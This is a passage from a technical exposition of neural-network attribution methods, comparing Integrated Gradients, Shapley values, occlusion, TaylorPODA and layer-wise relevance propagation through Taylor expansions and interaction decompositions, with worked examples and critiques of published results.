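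The network $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$, used earlier to test implementation invariance, is an extreme case. Near the baseline $(0, 0)$, the output neuron's sum is close to $-1$, so the output and all its derivatives are zero. The Taylor expansion at the baseline therefore predicts an output of 0 at $(3, 1)$, where the true output is 1. With masking, the output is 2 when only the first feature is unmasked, 0 when only the second is, and 1 when both are. The first feature therefore has an independent effect of 2 and the second has none. Their interaction effect is $1 - 2 - 0 + 0 = -1$, because the second feature lowers the output only when the first has raised it above zero.

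Dividends don't equal Taylor groups for this network, because the proof that they are equal assumes a Taylor expansion that holds at the input. A softplus network is the usual substitute for a ReLU network, but how much we can learn from it about the ReLU network depends on the level of detail.

Let $s_\alpha(z) = \ln(1 + e^{\alpha z})/\alpha$ be the adjustable softplus from the previous section. In their paper on Integrated Gradients, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, as $\alpha$ grows, the softplus network's outputs approach the ReLU network's uniformly, meaning that the largest gap over all inputs in the domain shrinks to zero. A dividend is a finite sum of outputs, so the softplus network's dividends approach the ReLU network's too.

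It does not work for individual Taylor terms. Around zero,

$$s_\alpha(z) = \frac{\ln 2}{\alpha} + \frac{z}{2} + \frac{\alpha z^2}{8} - \frac{\alpha^3 z^4}{192} + \dots$$

The second-order term grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the fourth-order term grows in proportion to $\alpha^3$. As the softplus approaches ReLU, these terms do not converge to second-order or fourth-order effects of ReLU itself.

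### Convergence far from the baseline

Softplus is smooth everywhere, but its Taylor series does not converge everywhere. The series around zero converges only for $|z| < \pi/\alpha$, because $1 + e^{\alpha z}$ is zero at the complex numbers $\pm i\pi/\alpha$ and a power series cannot converge beyond the nearest such point. This limit is about 3.14 for $\alpha = 1$ and about 0.31 for $\alpha = 10$, which approximates ReLU more closely. Moving the expansion point away from ReLU's corner at zero hardly helps the series converge on the other side. With $\alpha = 10$, an expansion around $z = 2$ converges only down to about $-0.02$.

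Beyond the limit, extra terms make the approximation worse. The ordinary softplus ($\alpha = 1$) equals 5.01 at $z = 5$. Expansions around zero give the following estimates.

| Highest order included | Estimate at $z = 5$ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.32 |
| 4 | 3.06 |
| 6 | 8.49 |
| 8 | $-1.81$ |

Taylor's theorem still holds, so each finite expansion plus its remainder equals the function. But the remainder does not shrink, so the infinite sum that defines the independent effect does not exist. The dividend does exist, and is $5.01 - 0.69 \approx 4.31$ when computed from the unrounded values.

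This exposes a flaw in the characterization of Integrated Gradients that requires continuity under Taylor approximation. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify that requirement by stating that the Taylor approximations of an analytic function converge on the whole domain, but softplus is analytic and its approximations do not. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 5, Integrated Gradients gives 4.31 for softplus but $-2.50$ for its eighth-order approximation, and the gap widens at higher orders. So Integrated Gradients itself violates the requirement. This problem does not arise for functions whose expansion around the baseline converges across the domain. One could extend the characterization to other functions by allowing any polynomials whose values and slopes approach those of the function, but the exponents would then come from the chosen polynomials and not from the network.

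Deng and colleagues tested a short expansion by rebuilding the attributions of seven methods from first-order and second-order terms alone and comparing the results with the methods' actual attributions. The models were second-order polynomials and a three-layer network, all trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The network used the sigmoid function, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLU. The average error was at most 0.16 per cent for the polynomials and at most 2.69 per cent for the network. The polynomials have no remainder, so their errors come only from numerical integration.

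These errors are small, but the test was easy. Deng and colleagues avoided ReLU networks because the kinks in these networks could cause large errors, and they made each baseline by adding random noise to the input. Small errors over such a short distance are weak evidence that an expansion from a black image would be accurate. Adding higher-order terms would also take a lot of computation, since an MNIST image's 784 pixels give 307,720 second-order terms and more than 80 million third-order ones. Listing all the dividends would take at least as much, because there is one for every set of pixels.

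The convergence of Integrated Gradients' softplus attributions to the ReLU ones, described earlier, does not depend on Taylor series. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn first show that the softplus network's gradients converge to the ReLU network's at almost every point of the domain. They then show that the softplus gradients stay bounded, so their average along the line from baseline to input also converges. The result therefore holds however far the baseline is from the input. It supports using softplus to study how Integrated Gradients behaves on a ReLU network, but it does not give the ReLU network any degree vectors.

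### The baseline decides what counts as an interaction

The study-room effects of 3 and 2 are calculated with an empty room as the baseline. If the baseline is instead a room with a desk and a lamp but no book, adding the book raises the score from 0 to 5. The book then has an independent effect of 5 and there is no interaction effect, even though the model and the scene are the same as before. "Independent" therefore means independent of *changes* in the other features, and the book's effect still depends partly on the desk and lamp that were already there.

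*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the theory, covered seven methods and made unbiased baseline selection one of three principles for a good attribution. The 2023 version also has three principles, but none of them covers the choice of baseline. This is a loss, because if the baseline gives an unhelpful split between independent and interaction effects, no rule for sharing out those effects can correct it.

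### Other ways to decompose a function

Masking with one baseline is only one way to remove a feature. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, define a general version that they call the canonical additive decomposition. It starts from a rule that turns $f$ into a function $P_T(f)$ that no longer depends on the features in $T$, and leaves $f$ unchanged when $T$ is empty. The component for a set $S$ is

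$$g_S(f) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, P_{N \setminus T}(f),$$

the same alternating sum as the dividend, with $P_{N \setminus T}(f)$ in place of $v(T)$.

They prove that every additive decomposition has this form, where an additive decomposition is any collection of components that add up to $f$, each depending only on the features in its own set. Given such components, we can define the result of removing all features outside $T$ as the sum of the components for $T$ and its subsets. The alternating sum then recovers the components, just as it recovered $J(S)$. The choice of removal rule therefore determines which interactions appear, and the formula alone is no evidence that they are real.

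Replacing removed features with their values from a single baseline gives the dividends, a result statisticians call the anchored decomposition. Functional ANOVA, which dates back to Wassily Hoeffding's work in 1948, assumes that the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and removes a feature by averaging the function over all of that feature's values. Each of its components is the average of the corresponding anchored component over all baselines in that range. Other rules average over the data, either by copying the removed features' values from randomly chosen examples or by taking the conditional expectation given the remaining features.

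The table applies these rules to $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. The last two rows assume data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and uniform between 0 and 1.

| How features are removed | Constant | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Baseline $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Functional ANOVA | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Values copied from random examples | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
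| Conditional expectation | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | $-2/3$ |

Every row adds up to 1, but the interaction ranges from $-2/3$ to 1.

Gevaert and Saeys propose properties for choosing between such decompositions. One is minimality, which roughly means that a decomposition contains no interactions that another decomposition could do without. The anchored decomposition and functional ANOVA are minimal, but the conditional decomposition is not, and its components reflect the data as well as the model. For example, if $f = x_1$, and the data always have $x_2 = x_1$ with a mean of zero, its components at $(1, 1)$ are 1 for the first feature, 1 for the second and $-1$ for the pair, even though $f$ uses only the first feature.

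Another property, idempotence, requires that decomposing a component a second time returns the same component and nothing else. Copying values from random examples violates this when features are correlated. For $x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$, where both features have mean zero and their product has mean $c$, the interaction component is $x_1 x_2 + c$. Decomposing that component again yields independent effects of $-c$ for each feature, so it was not purely an interaction by the method's own standard. The anchored decomposition is idempotent, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's results on synergy functions imply.

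A decomposition can pass both tests without its interactions being pure. Gevaert and Saeys point out that one can design a minimal and idempotent decomposition that moves a feature's direct effect into the largest interaction containing it. They regard a precise definition of a pure interaction as an open problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do define a pure interaction of $S$, as one that depends on exactly the features in $S$ and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. The two positions are compatible because this definition presupposes a baseline, and the study room example shows how much depends on which baseline is chosen.

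## Attribution as the allocation of effects, and what becomes of the axioms

An independent effect comes from one feature, but an interaction effect comes from several at once, and an attribution must still give each feature a single number. Deng, Zou and colleagues prove that fourteen attribution methods all do this by dividing the same effects among the features. In *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions* (2024), the journal version of the 2023 preprint, they identify the essential difference among the methods as the share of each effect that each feature receives.

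### The allocation formula

The attribution to feature $i$ is a weighted sum of all the effects:

$$A_i = \sum_{j} w_{i,j}\,\psi(j) + \sum_{|S| \ge 2} w_{i,S}\,J(S).$$

The allocation weight $w_{i,j}$ is the share of feature $j$'s independent effect that goes to feature $i$, and $w_{i,S}$ is feature $i$'s share of the interaction effect of $S$. A finer version gives every Taylor term a weight of its own:

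$$A_i = \sum_{\kappa \neq 0} w_i(\kappa)\,I(\kappa).$$

Some methods need the finer version. For example, the two terms of $x_1^2 x_2 - x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline are 1 and $-1$, so the interaction effect of the pair is zero, and there are no independent effects. Every weighted sum of these effects is therefore zero, but Integrated Gradients gives $(1/6, -1/6)$ because it divides the two terms in different proportions.

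The result is informative because, for methods that treat the model as a single function, each method's weights follow a fixed rule that applies to every model and input. If the weights could be chosen freely, the formula could reproduce any attribution as long as one term was non-zero.

### How each method divides a term

Occlusion masks feature $i$, so the drop in the output is the sum of all the terms that contain $i$. Every feature in a term therefore gets the whole term, with a weight of 1.

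The Shapley value gives each feature in $S$ a share of $1/|S|$ of a term that involves the features in $S$. As features move from their baseline values to their input values in a random order, the term stays at zero until the last feature in $S$ moves. The whole term then counts as that feature's contribution, and each of the $|S|$ features is equally likely to come last.

For Integrated Gradients, write $|\kappa|$ for the total degree $\kappa_1 + \dots + \kappa_n$. At a fraction $t$ of the way from baseline to input, every factor $x_j - b_j$ of the term shrinks to $t(x_j - b_j)$. Differentiating with respect to $x_i$ lowers the total degree by one, so the slope is proportional to $t^{|\kappa| - 1}$, and the attribution from this term is

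$$\kappa_i\, I(\kappa) \int_0^1 t^{|\kappa| - 1}\,dt = \frac{\kappa_i}{|\kappa|}\, I(\kappa).$$

Each feature's share is its exponent divided by the total degree.

Gradient × input, with a zero baseline, uses only the slope at $t = 1$. Without the integral, nothing is divided by $|\kappa|$, so the weight is $\kappa_i$ and the weights add up to the total degree. The table applies the four rules to $x_1^2 x_2$ at $(3, 2)$, where the term equals 18.

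| Method | Weights | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | $(1, 1)$ | $(18, 18)$ | 36 |
| Shapley value | $(1/2, 1/2)$ | $(9, 9)$ | 18 |
| Integrated Gradients | $(2/3, 1/3)$ | $(12, 6)$ | 18 |
| Gradient × input | $(2, 1)$ | $(36, 18)$ | 54 |

For a function with several terms, one applies the weights to each term and adds up each feature's shares. The function $4x_1 + x_1 x_2 + x_1^2 x_2$ from the previous section has terms of 12, 6 and 18 at this input. The Shapley value is $(12 + 3 + 9,\; 3 + 9) = (24, 12)$, and Integrated Gradients gives $(12 + 3 + 12,\; 3 + 6) = (27, 9)$.

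The weights also show when methods must agree. If no feature has an exponent above 1, then $\kappa_i / |\kappa|$ equals $1/|S|$, so Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give the same attributions, as do gradient × input and occlusion. The study-room score, $3\,\text{book} + 2\,\text{desk} \cdot \text{lamp} \cdot \text{book}$, meets this condition. With all three objects present, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give the book $3\tfrac{2}{3}$ and the desk and lamp $\tfrac{2}{3}$ each, while occlusion and gradient × input give the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each.

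The rules for occlusion and the Shapley value hold without a Taylor expansion because they need only the total effect of each set of features, which is given by its Harsanyi dividend. The rule for Integrated Gradients uses the exponents of the Taylor terms, so it requires an expansion that converges.

Four of the remaining methods also treat the model as one function. Prediction Difference averages occlusion over many baselines, and Expected Gradients does the same with Integrated Gradients. Each feature's share of an effect is the same for every baseline, but the effects themselves differ. Occlusion-patch blanks out a block of pixels and gives every pixel in the block the whole drop in the output. If pixels 1 and 2 form a block and the model is $x_1 x_3$, pixel 2 gets the whole product although the output doesn't depend on that pixel. Grad-CAM scores locations in a convolutional layer by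 multiplying the activations in each channel by the channel's average gradient. Deng and colleagues analyse these scores, before Grad-CAM sets the negative ones to zero, as gradient × input applied to a linear model of the channel averages.

### Three principles and the verdicts

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful attribution:

- Low approximation error: the Taylor terms that the method uses should leave only a negligible part of the output unexplained.
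- No allocation to unrelated features: $w_i(\kappa) = 0$ whenever $\kappa_i = 0$.
- Complete allocation: $\sum_i w_i(\kappa) = 1$ for every term.

These are their verdicts on the eight methods above.

| Method | Low approximation error | No unrelated allocation | Complete allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | No | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion | Yes | Yes | No |
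| Prediction Difference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Occlusion-patch | Yes | No | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The other six methods, including forms of LRP and DeepLIFT, pass scores back through the network. Deng and colleagues analyse them one layer at a time. They add that a method can satisfy all three principles without being ideal.

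### Gradient × input and the point of expansion

The verdict that gradient × input satisfies "complete allocation" looks wrong, because the method's attributions for $x_1^2 x_2$ add up to 54 when the output is 18.

This is because Deng and colleagues expand the function at a different point for gradient × input. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) expanded at the input throughout. The 2023 preprint moves the expansion to the baseline, which it calls more standard, but its proof for gradient × input still expands at the input.

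Expanding $x_1^2 x_2$ at the input $(3, 2)$ and evaluating the result at $(0, 0)$ gives

$$0 = 18 - (36 + 18) + (18 + 36) - 18,$$

with the terms grouped by order. Gradient × input takes the two first-order terms, 36 and 18, assigns each to its own feature and ignores everything else. On this reading it allocates each term it uses exactly once, and its fault is the large part of the expansion that it leaves out. Expanded at the baseline, the same function has a single term of 18. Gradient × input now leaves nothing out, but it hands out that term three times over. It passes low approximation error and fails complete allocation, the reverse of the published verdict.

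Even at the input, the published verdict that gradient × input satisfies complete allocation holds only if the principle applies just to the terms that a method uses. Deng and colleagues define the principle over every term, and the terms that gradient × input ignores have weights that sum to 0. In the weaker form, complete allocation doesn't imply completeness unless the approximation error is also zero.

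The description of occlusion depends on the expansion point in a similar way. Occlusion attributes to each feature the change in output when that feature alone moves between its input value and its baseline value, which is the feature's independent effect if the expansion starts from the input. For $x_1^2 x_2$, the independent effects in an expansion from the input are 18 and 18, and the interaction effect is $-18$. So occlusion counts a positive interaction twice if the expansion starts from the baseline, and omits a negative one if it starts from the input, although the attributions are the same. Both descriptions show that the attributions of occlusion and gradient × input don't sum to the change in output, which makes this the safer conclusion to rely on.

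### What the experiments test

The fitting test in the previous section rebuilt attributions from first-order and second-order terms. On the sigmoid network, the average errors were 0.82 per cent for Integrated Gradients, 0.90 for Expected Gradients and 1.18 for the Shapley value, compared with 2.36 to 2.69 for the three occlusion methods. Occlusion counts every omitted term once for each feature in it, which may explain its larger errors.

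Gradient × input had an error of exactly 0, even on the sigmoid network, which has terms of every order. This error of 0 isn't evidence for the theory, because the rewritten attribution is the same formula as the original. For the other methods, the algebra guarantees a perfect fit if the expansion converges and includes every term. The test therefore measures how much the higher-order terms matter close to the baseline. It can't show that one way of dividing the effects is more faithful than another.

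Two further experiments compare the principles with existing measures of quality. Infidelity measures how well the attributions predict the effect of a random change $p$ to the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_p\Bigl[\bigl(p^\top A - (f(x) - f(x - p))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Deng and colleagues removed squares of pixels from MNIST digits and tested a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each with three layers and sigmoid activations. Methods that satisfy all three principles usually had lower infidelity. This result follows partly from how infidelity is defined. It penalises violations of something close to Sensitivity-n, the condition that attributions should add up to the change in output when a group of features is removed, so a method that counts interactions several times will tend to score badly.

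The bounding-box experiment used two classifiers, VGG-16 and VGG-19, on ImageNet photographs in which a hand-drawn box around the object covers less than 33 per cent of the image. If the box contains $m$ pixels, the score is the fraction of the $m$ highest-ranked pixels that lie inside it. Methods that satisfy all three principles scored slightly higher on average. The objection from the butterfly example applies here too, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that human intuition need not match the network's logic.

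Both experiments compare methods by the number of principles they satisfy. That count gives equal weight to ignoring the higher-order terms and crediting an irrelevant pixel. It also relies on the table's doubtful judgments about which principles a method satisfies. For example, gradient × input satisfies two principles in the table, but only one if complete allocation covers every term of the expansion at the input.

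### The axioms as conditions on weights

The allocation formula turns most of the axioms into simple statements about weights. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point this out for synergy functions, which are the dividends viewed as functions of the input. In their account, completeness makes the shares of each synergy add up to one, the dummy axiom restricts those shares to the synergy's own features, and linearity lets us treat each synergy separately.

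The translation below extends this to individual Taylor terms. It is derived from the formula, and Deng and colleagues do not state it as a theorem. It assumes that the weights $w_i(\kappa)$ depend only on the degree vector and that the model is a polynomial, so all sums are finite and the expansion is exact.

| Axiom | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The weights of each term add up to 1. |
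| Dummy | A feature gets nothing from terms that do not contain it. |
| Sensitivity | Follows from the conditions for completeness and dummy. |
| Linearity | None; fixed weights guarantee it. |
| Affine scale invariance | None; fixed weights guarantee it. |
| Symmetry | It is enough that relabelling the features relabels the weights. |
| Implementation invariance | None; the formula presupposes it. |

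A method is complete if the weights of each term add up to 1, because the attributions then add up to the sum of all the terms, which is $f(x) - f(b)$. Conversely, a method that is complete on every polynomial must be complete on a polynomial with a single term, so that term's weights must add up to 1.

The dummy axiom holds if a feature gets nothing from terms that do not contain it. A function that does not depend on feature $i$ has only such terms, so the feature's attribution is zero. The converse again follows from single-term polynomials. Together, the conditions for completeness and dummy settle the independent effects, because a term in $x_i$ alone must go entirely to feature $i$. Sensitivity also follows, because if only one feature has changed, the only non-zero terms are those in that feature alone, and it gets the whole change in the output.

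Linearity holds because each Taylor term of $\alpha f + \beta g$ is $\alpha$ times the term of $f$ plus $\beta$ times the term of $g$, and the weights are the same for all three functions. Affine scale invariance holds because a change of units multiplies the derivative in a term and the power of $x_i - b_i$ by factors that cancel, so the term keeps its value and its exponents. A non-linear change, such as recording the side of a square instead of its area, alters the exponents.

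Symmetry requires equal shares for $x_1 x_2$, where the two features play the same role, but not for $x_1^2 x_2$. Even if completeness is also required, the squared feature may get any share, as long as the squared feature in $x_1 x_2^2$ gets the same share.

Implementation invariance needs no condition because Taylor terms consist of derivatives, which are the same for equivalent networks. The allocation view therefore cannot be used to argue for implementation invariance, or to detect a violation of it when applied to the whole model. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume implementation invariance explicitly by excluding methods that use a model's internal structure.

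### Equal or proportional shares

Equal shares and proportional shares both meet every condition in the table, so neither these axioms nor the three principles are enough to decide between the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients. That decision needs an extra requirement, and the weights show that a small one is enough.

Suppose one adds proportionality, the axiom about functions that depend only on the sum of the features. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ with a zero baseline, it requires

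$$A_1 = x_1 (x_1 + x_2)^2 = x_1^3 + 2x_1^2 x_2 + x_1 x_2^2.$$

The expansion of $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ contains $3x_1^2 x_2$ and $3x_1 x_2^2$, so $x_1$ must therefore get two thirds of the first term and one third of the second. Integrated Gradients uses these shares, and its shares for all other terms follow in the same way from higher powers of longer sums. If the attributions must instead depend only on the masked outputs, a method must divide $x_1^2 x_2$ and $x_1 x_2$ alike at $(1, 1)$, because the two functions have the same masked outputs there. Symmetry then gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal shares of both functions.

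Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue for proportional shares with the function $x_1^{100} x_2$ at $(2, 2)$, where the output is $2^{101}$. The Shapley value gives each feature half of the output, which they call unsophisticated and intuitively incorrect. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101, which they find much more equitable. The shares do not depend on the sizes of the factors, although the example is persuasive because $x_1$ contributes a factor of $2^{100}$ and $x_2$ a factor of only 2. At $(1, 2)$, $x_1$ contributes a factor of 1, and Integrated Gradients still gives it 100/101 of the output. If the data recorded $x_1^{100}$ as the feature, the shares would be equal.

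Deng and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that Integrated Gradients may be biased towards bright pixels, because it tends to give more of an interaction to a pixel with a larger value, and that the Shapley value may therefore suit image classification better. The weights in Integrated Gradients depend on exponents, not brightness, but the tendency can arise when several terms combine. For example, the terms of $x_1^2 x_2 + x_1 x_2^2$ at $(3, 1)$ are 9 and 3, and the brighter pixel has the higher exponent in the larger term. Integrated Gradients gives $(7, 5)$, while the Shapley value gives $(6, 6)$. Whether the $(7, 5)$ split is biased is a matter of opinion, since the function also responds differently to the two pixels along the path from black to the input.

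The principles allow far worse choices than these two. Consider a method that splits $x_1 x_2$ equally, gives all of $x_1^2 x_2$ to the unsquared feature and all of $x_1^3 x_2$ to the cubed one, with the same rule when the features swap places and equal shares for all other terms. It satisfies the three principles and every axiom in the table. Now apply it to

$$f = 3x_1 x_2 - 3x_1^2 x_2 + x_1^3 x_2$$

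at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline. The terms are 3, $-3$ and 1, so the attributions are $1.5 + 1 = 2.5$ for $x_1$ and $1.5 - 3 = -1.5$ for $x_2$. But $f$ equals $x_2\bigl(1 - (1 - x_1)^3\bigr)$, which never falls as either feature rises from 0 to 1. A negative attribution to $x_2$ makes no sense here, and non-decreasing positivity forbids it. That axiom constrains how the weights of different terms fit together, whereas the principles look at one term at a time.

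### Allocating effects to groups

One way to avoid the dispute over shares is to leave some interactions undivided. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the allocation view to methods that score groups of up to $k$ features as well as single features. An interaction among $k$ or fewer features can be assigned whole to that group's score, so only larger interactions need to be divided.

They show that some existing methods divide effects more than they need to. Integrated Hessians, introduced in *Explaining Explanations*, applies Integrated Gradients twice to score pairs of features. For $x_1^2 x_2$, it gives only 4/9 of the term to the pair, 4/9 to $x_1$ alone and 1/9 to $x_2$ alone, although neither feature has any effect on its own. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's corrected version assigns all single and pairwise effects directly and uses Integrated Hessians only for interactions of three or more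 features.

Those larger interactions can again be divided equally or proportionally. With $k = 2$, the Shapley–Taylor interaction index divides $x_1^2 x_2 x_3$ equally among the three pairs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's alternative, Sum of Powers, takes the exponents into account and gives 3/8 to each pair that contains $x_1$ and 1/4 to the remaining pair. They think a single best method is unlikely to exist, because different combinations of axioms lead to different methods, and they advise choosing according to the application. For instance, an index that distributes larger interactions among pairs suits someone searching for strong pairs.

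### Tuning the shares: TaylorPODA

If the axioms leave the shares open, one can also fit them to each prediction. Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos (2025), in *TaylorPODA*, object that fixed shares, such as the equal ones of the Shapley value, are arbitrary when little is known about the model. They keep three postulates. Precision gives each independent effect entirely to its own feature, federation confines each interaction effect to the features involved, and zero-discrepancy is completeness. Within these limits, the shares are free:

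$$A_i = f(x) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) - \sum_{S \ni i,\; |S| \ge 2} (1 - \xi_{i,S})\,H(S), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} \xi_{i,S} = 1.$$

The method starts from the occlusion attribution, which includes all of every interaction involving feature $i$, and subtracts the share of each that is allocated to other features. Setting every $\xi_{i,S}$ to $1/|S|$ gives the Shapley value.

Tang and colleagues choose the shares by drawing 16 random sets and keeping the one with the lowest score on a measure called AUP. To compute AUP, they rank the features by the absolute size of their attributions, reveal them to the model in that order, and add up the distance between the model's expected output and its actual output after each step. A low AUP means that the top-ranked features soon recover the prediction.

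Tang and colleagues compared methods on six tabular datasets, using small networks with smooth activations and 100 test examples per dataset. TaylorPODA had a lower average AUP than the Shapley value on all six, for example 0.092 against 0.161 on a dataset about the age of abalone. This is unsurprising, because TaylorPODA selects its shares by AUP. WeightedSHAP, an earlier Shapley variant that also tunes its weights by AUP, did better than TaylorPODA on four of the six, but its attributions need not add up to the output. On separate measures of ranking quality, TaylorPODA beat the Shapley value clearly on the three regression datasets and by at most 0.01 on the three classification datasets.

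All these measures depend only on the order of the features, so they are weak evidence of whether the shares are right. In the study room with an empty-room baseline, the book comes first however the interaction is divided, because its independent effect is 3 and the interaction is only 2. Revealing the book gives a score of 3, adding the desk or the lamp leaves it at 3, and adding the last object raises it to 5. AUP is therefore $2 + 2 + 0 = 4$ for every division. TaylorPODA might give the lamp 90 per cent of the interaction or 5 per cent, depending on the random draw.

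The example also shows that tuning makes the method violate symmetry, since the desk and the lamp are interchangeable but will almost never get equal shares. Tuning also makes it violate linearity, because the shares now depend on the model. Neither axiom is among Tang and colleagues' postulates.

The link to Taylor terms is weaker than the name suggests. Tang and colleagues define a masked output as the expected output over the missing features, but the proof that dividends equal groups of Taylor terms requires a single baseline. The attributions still add up, but they allocate the effects from a different decomposition.

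Tang and colleagues can compute every dividend for the tabular datasets, which have at most nine features, but not for MNIST images, where they subtract only the interactions of small sets. They justify this by citing evidence that most interactions in trained networks are close to zero, and find the same in their network for Californian house prices, where most dividends are below 5 per cent of the largest. But many small interactions can add up to a large total. The shortened formula credits every feature in a larger set with that set's whole interaction, as occlusion does, so the attributions are no longer guaranteed to be complete.

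## How the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation measure up

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of rules, and a developer can use different ones in different layers of the same network. Every rule passes a neuron's relevance back to its inputs, but the rules differ in how they treat positive and negative contributions. The axioms LRP satisfies therefore depend on the rule.

### Five rules for passing back relevance

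Write $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ for the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer, and $z_k$ for the whole sum in neuron $k$, including its bias $c_k$. In this notation, the basic rule, LRP-0, is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k .$$

If positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $z_k$ is close to zero and the shares become huge. The ε rule limits them by moving the denominator away from zero:

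$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k .$$

The γ rule favours positive contributions. With $w^+$ for $\max(w, 0)$, and the same notation for biases, it is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{c_k + \gamma c_k^+ + \sum_i a_i\,(w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}\,R_k .$$

The γ rule reduces to LRP-0 when γ is zero. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021) consider the γ rule particularly robust and suited to the lower convolutional layers of image classifiers. They use LRP-0 or the ε rule in other layers.

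The αβ rule handles the two signs separately. With $z_{jk}^+$ and $z_{jk}^-$ for the positive and negative parts of a contribution, it is

$$R_j = \sum_k \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i z_{ik}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_i z_{ik}^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

A higher β makes evidence against the prediction more visible. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the rule ignores negative contributions altogether and becomes the z⁺ rule:

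$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i z_{ik}^+}\,R_k .$$

Deep Taylor Decomposition derives the z⁺ rule from a particular choice of root points, so Deng and colleagues list the rule as Deep Taylor.

The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ shows how the rules differ. At $(3, 1)$ it receives contributions of 3 and $-1$ and outputs 2.

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | $-1$ | 2 |
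| ε, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 2.4 | $-0.8$ | 1.6 |
| γ, with $\gamma = 1$ | 2.4 | $-0.4$ | 2 |
| αβ, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ | 4 | $-2$ | 2 |
| z⁺ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The z⁺ rule assigns all the relevance to $x_1$, although $x_2$ lowered the output from 3 to 2. Ancona and colleagues object that the rule assumes the input contains no negative evidence, which was false for the tasks they studied.

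The αβ rule has a different problem, because it fixes the total negative relevance in advance. At $(3, 0.001)$, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, it gives about 6 to $x_1$ and about $-3$ to $x_2$, although $x_2$ changes the output by only 0.001. If $x_2$ is exactly zero, no input receives the negative share, and $x_1$ gets 6 for an output of 3. Preserving conservation then requires an exception for neurons without negative contributions, which pass back their relevance unchanged.

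*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* tested the αβ and γ rules on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks by removing the highest-ranked pixels first. The attributions became less faithful when β was too high or γ too low. The paper also proves that, under the αβ rule, the positive attributions after $t$ layers add up to at most $2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t$ times the output, whatever the weights are. This bound is loose, since for $\beta = 1$ and three layers it allows positive attributions of 32 times the output, with negative ones to balance them.

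### Biases

Biases absorb relevance under LRP-0, the ε rule and the γ rule, and the γ rule boosts positive biases along with positive weights. Deng and colleagues state the αβ and z⁺ rules without a bias term, so the inputs receive all the relevance, including any that is due to the bias.

If the z⁺ rule leaves out the bias, it fails when a neuron is active only because of its bias. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ outputs 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, but its only input makes a negative contribution, so the rule's denominator is zero. Counting the bias as a positive contribution makes the denominator nonzero, but the bias then receives all the relevance and $x$ receives none. This violates sensitivity, because changing $x$ alone from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output from 1 to 0.5.

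### LRP-0 is gradient × input on ReLU networks

LRP-0 gives the same attributions as gradient × input on any ReLU network when its denominators include the biases. To prove this, let $g_k = \partial f / \partial a_k$ be the derivative of the output with respect to the activation of neuron $k$. We show that $R_k = a_k g_k$ in every layer.

This holds at the output neuron, where the relevance is $f$ and the slope is 1. Now suppose that it holds for all the neurons $k$ in one layer. For a neuron $j$ in the layer below, LRP-0 gives

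$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,a_k g_k = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{a_k}{z_k}\,g_k .$$

The ratio $a_k / z_k$ is 1 when the ReLU in neuron $k$ is on, because then $a_k = z_k$, and 0 when it is off, because then $a_k = 0$. This is the slope of the ReLU, so the sum on the right is the chain rule for $\partial f / \partial a_j$. Therefore $R_j = a_j g_j$, and repeating the step down to the input layer gives gradient × input.

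The proof holds only if $z_k$ includes the bias. Without the bias, the ratio for an active neuron is $a_k / (z_k - c_k)$, which is not the slope. This is why LRP without biases gave different attributions for the equivalent networks $f$ and $g$ in the section on implementation invariance.

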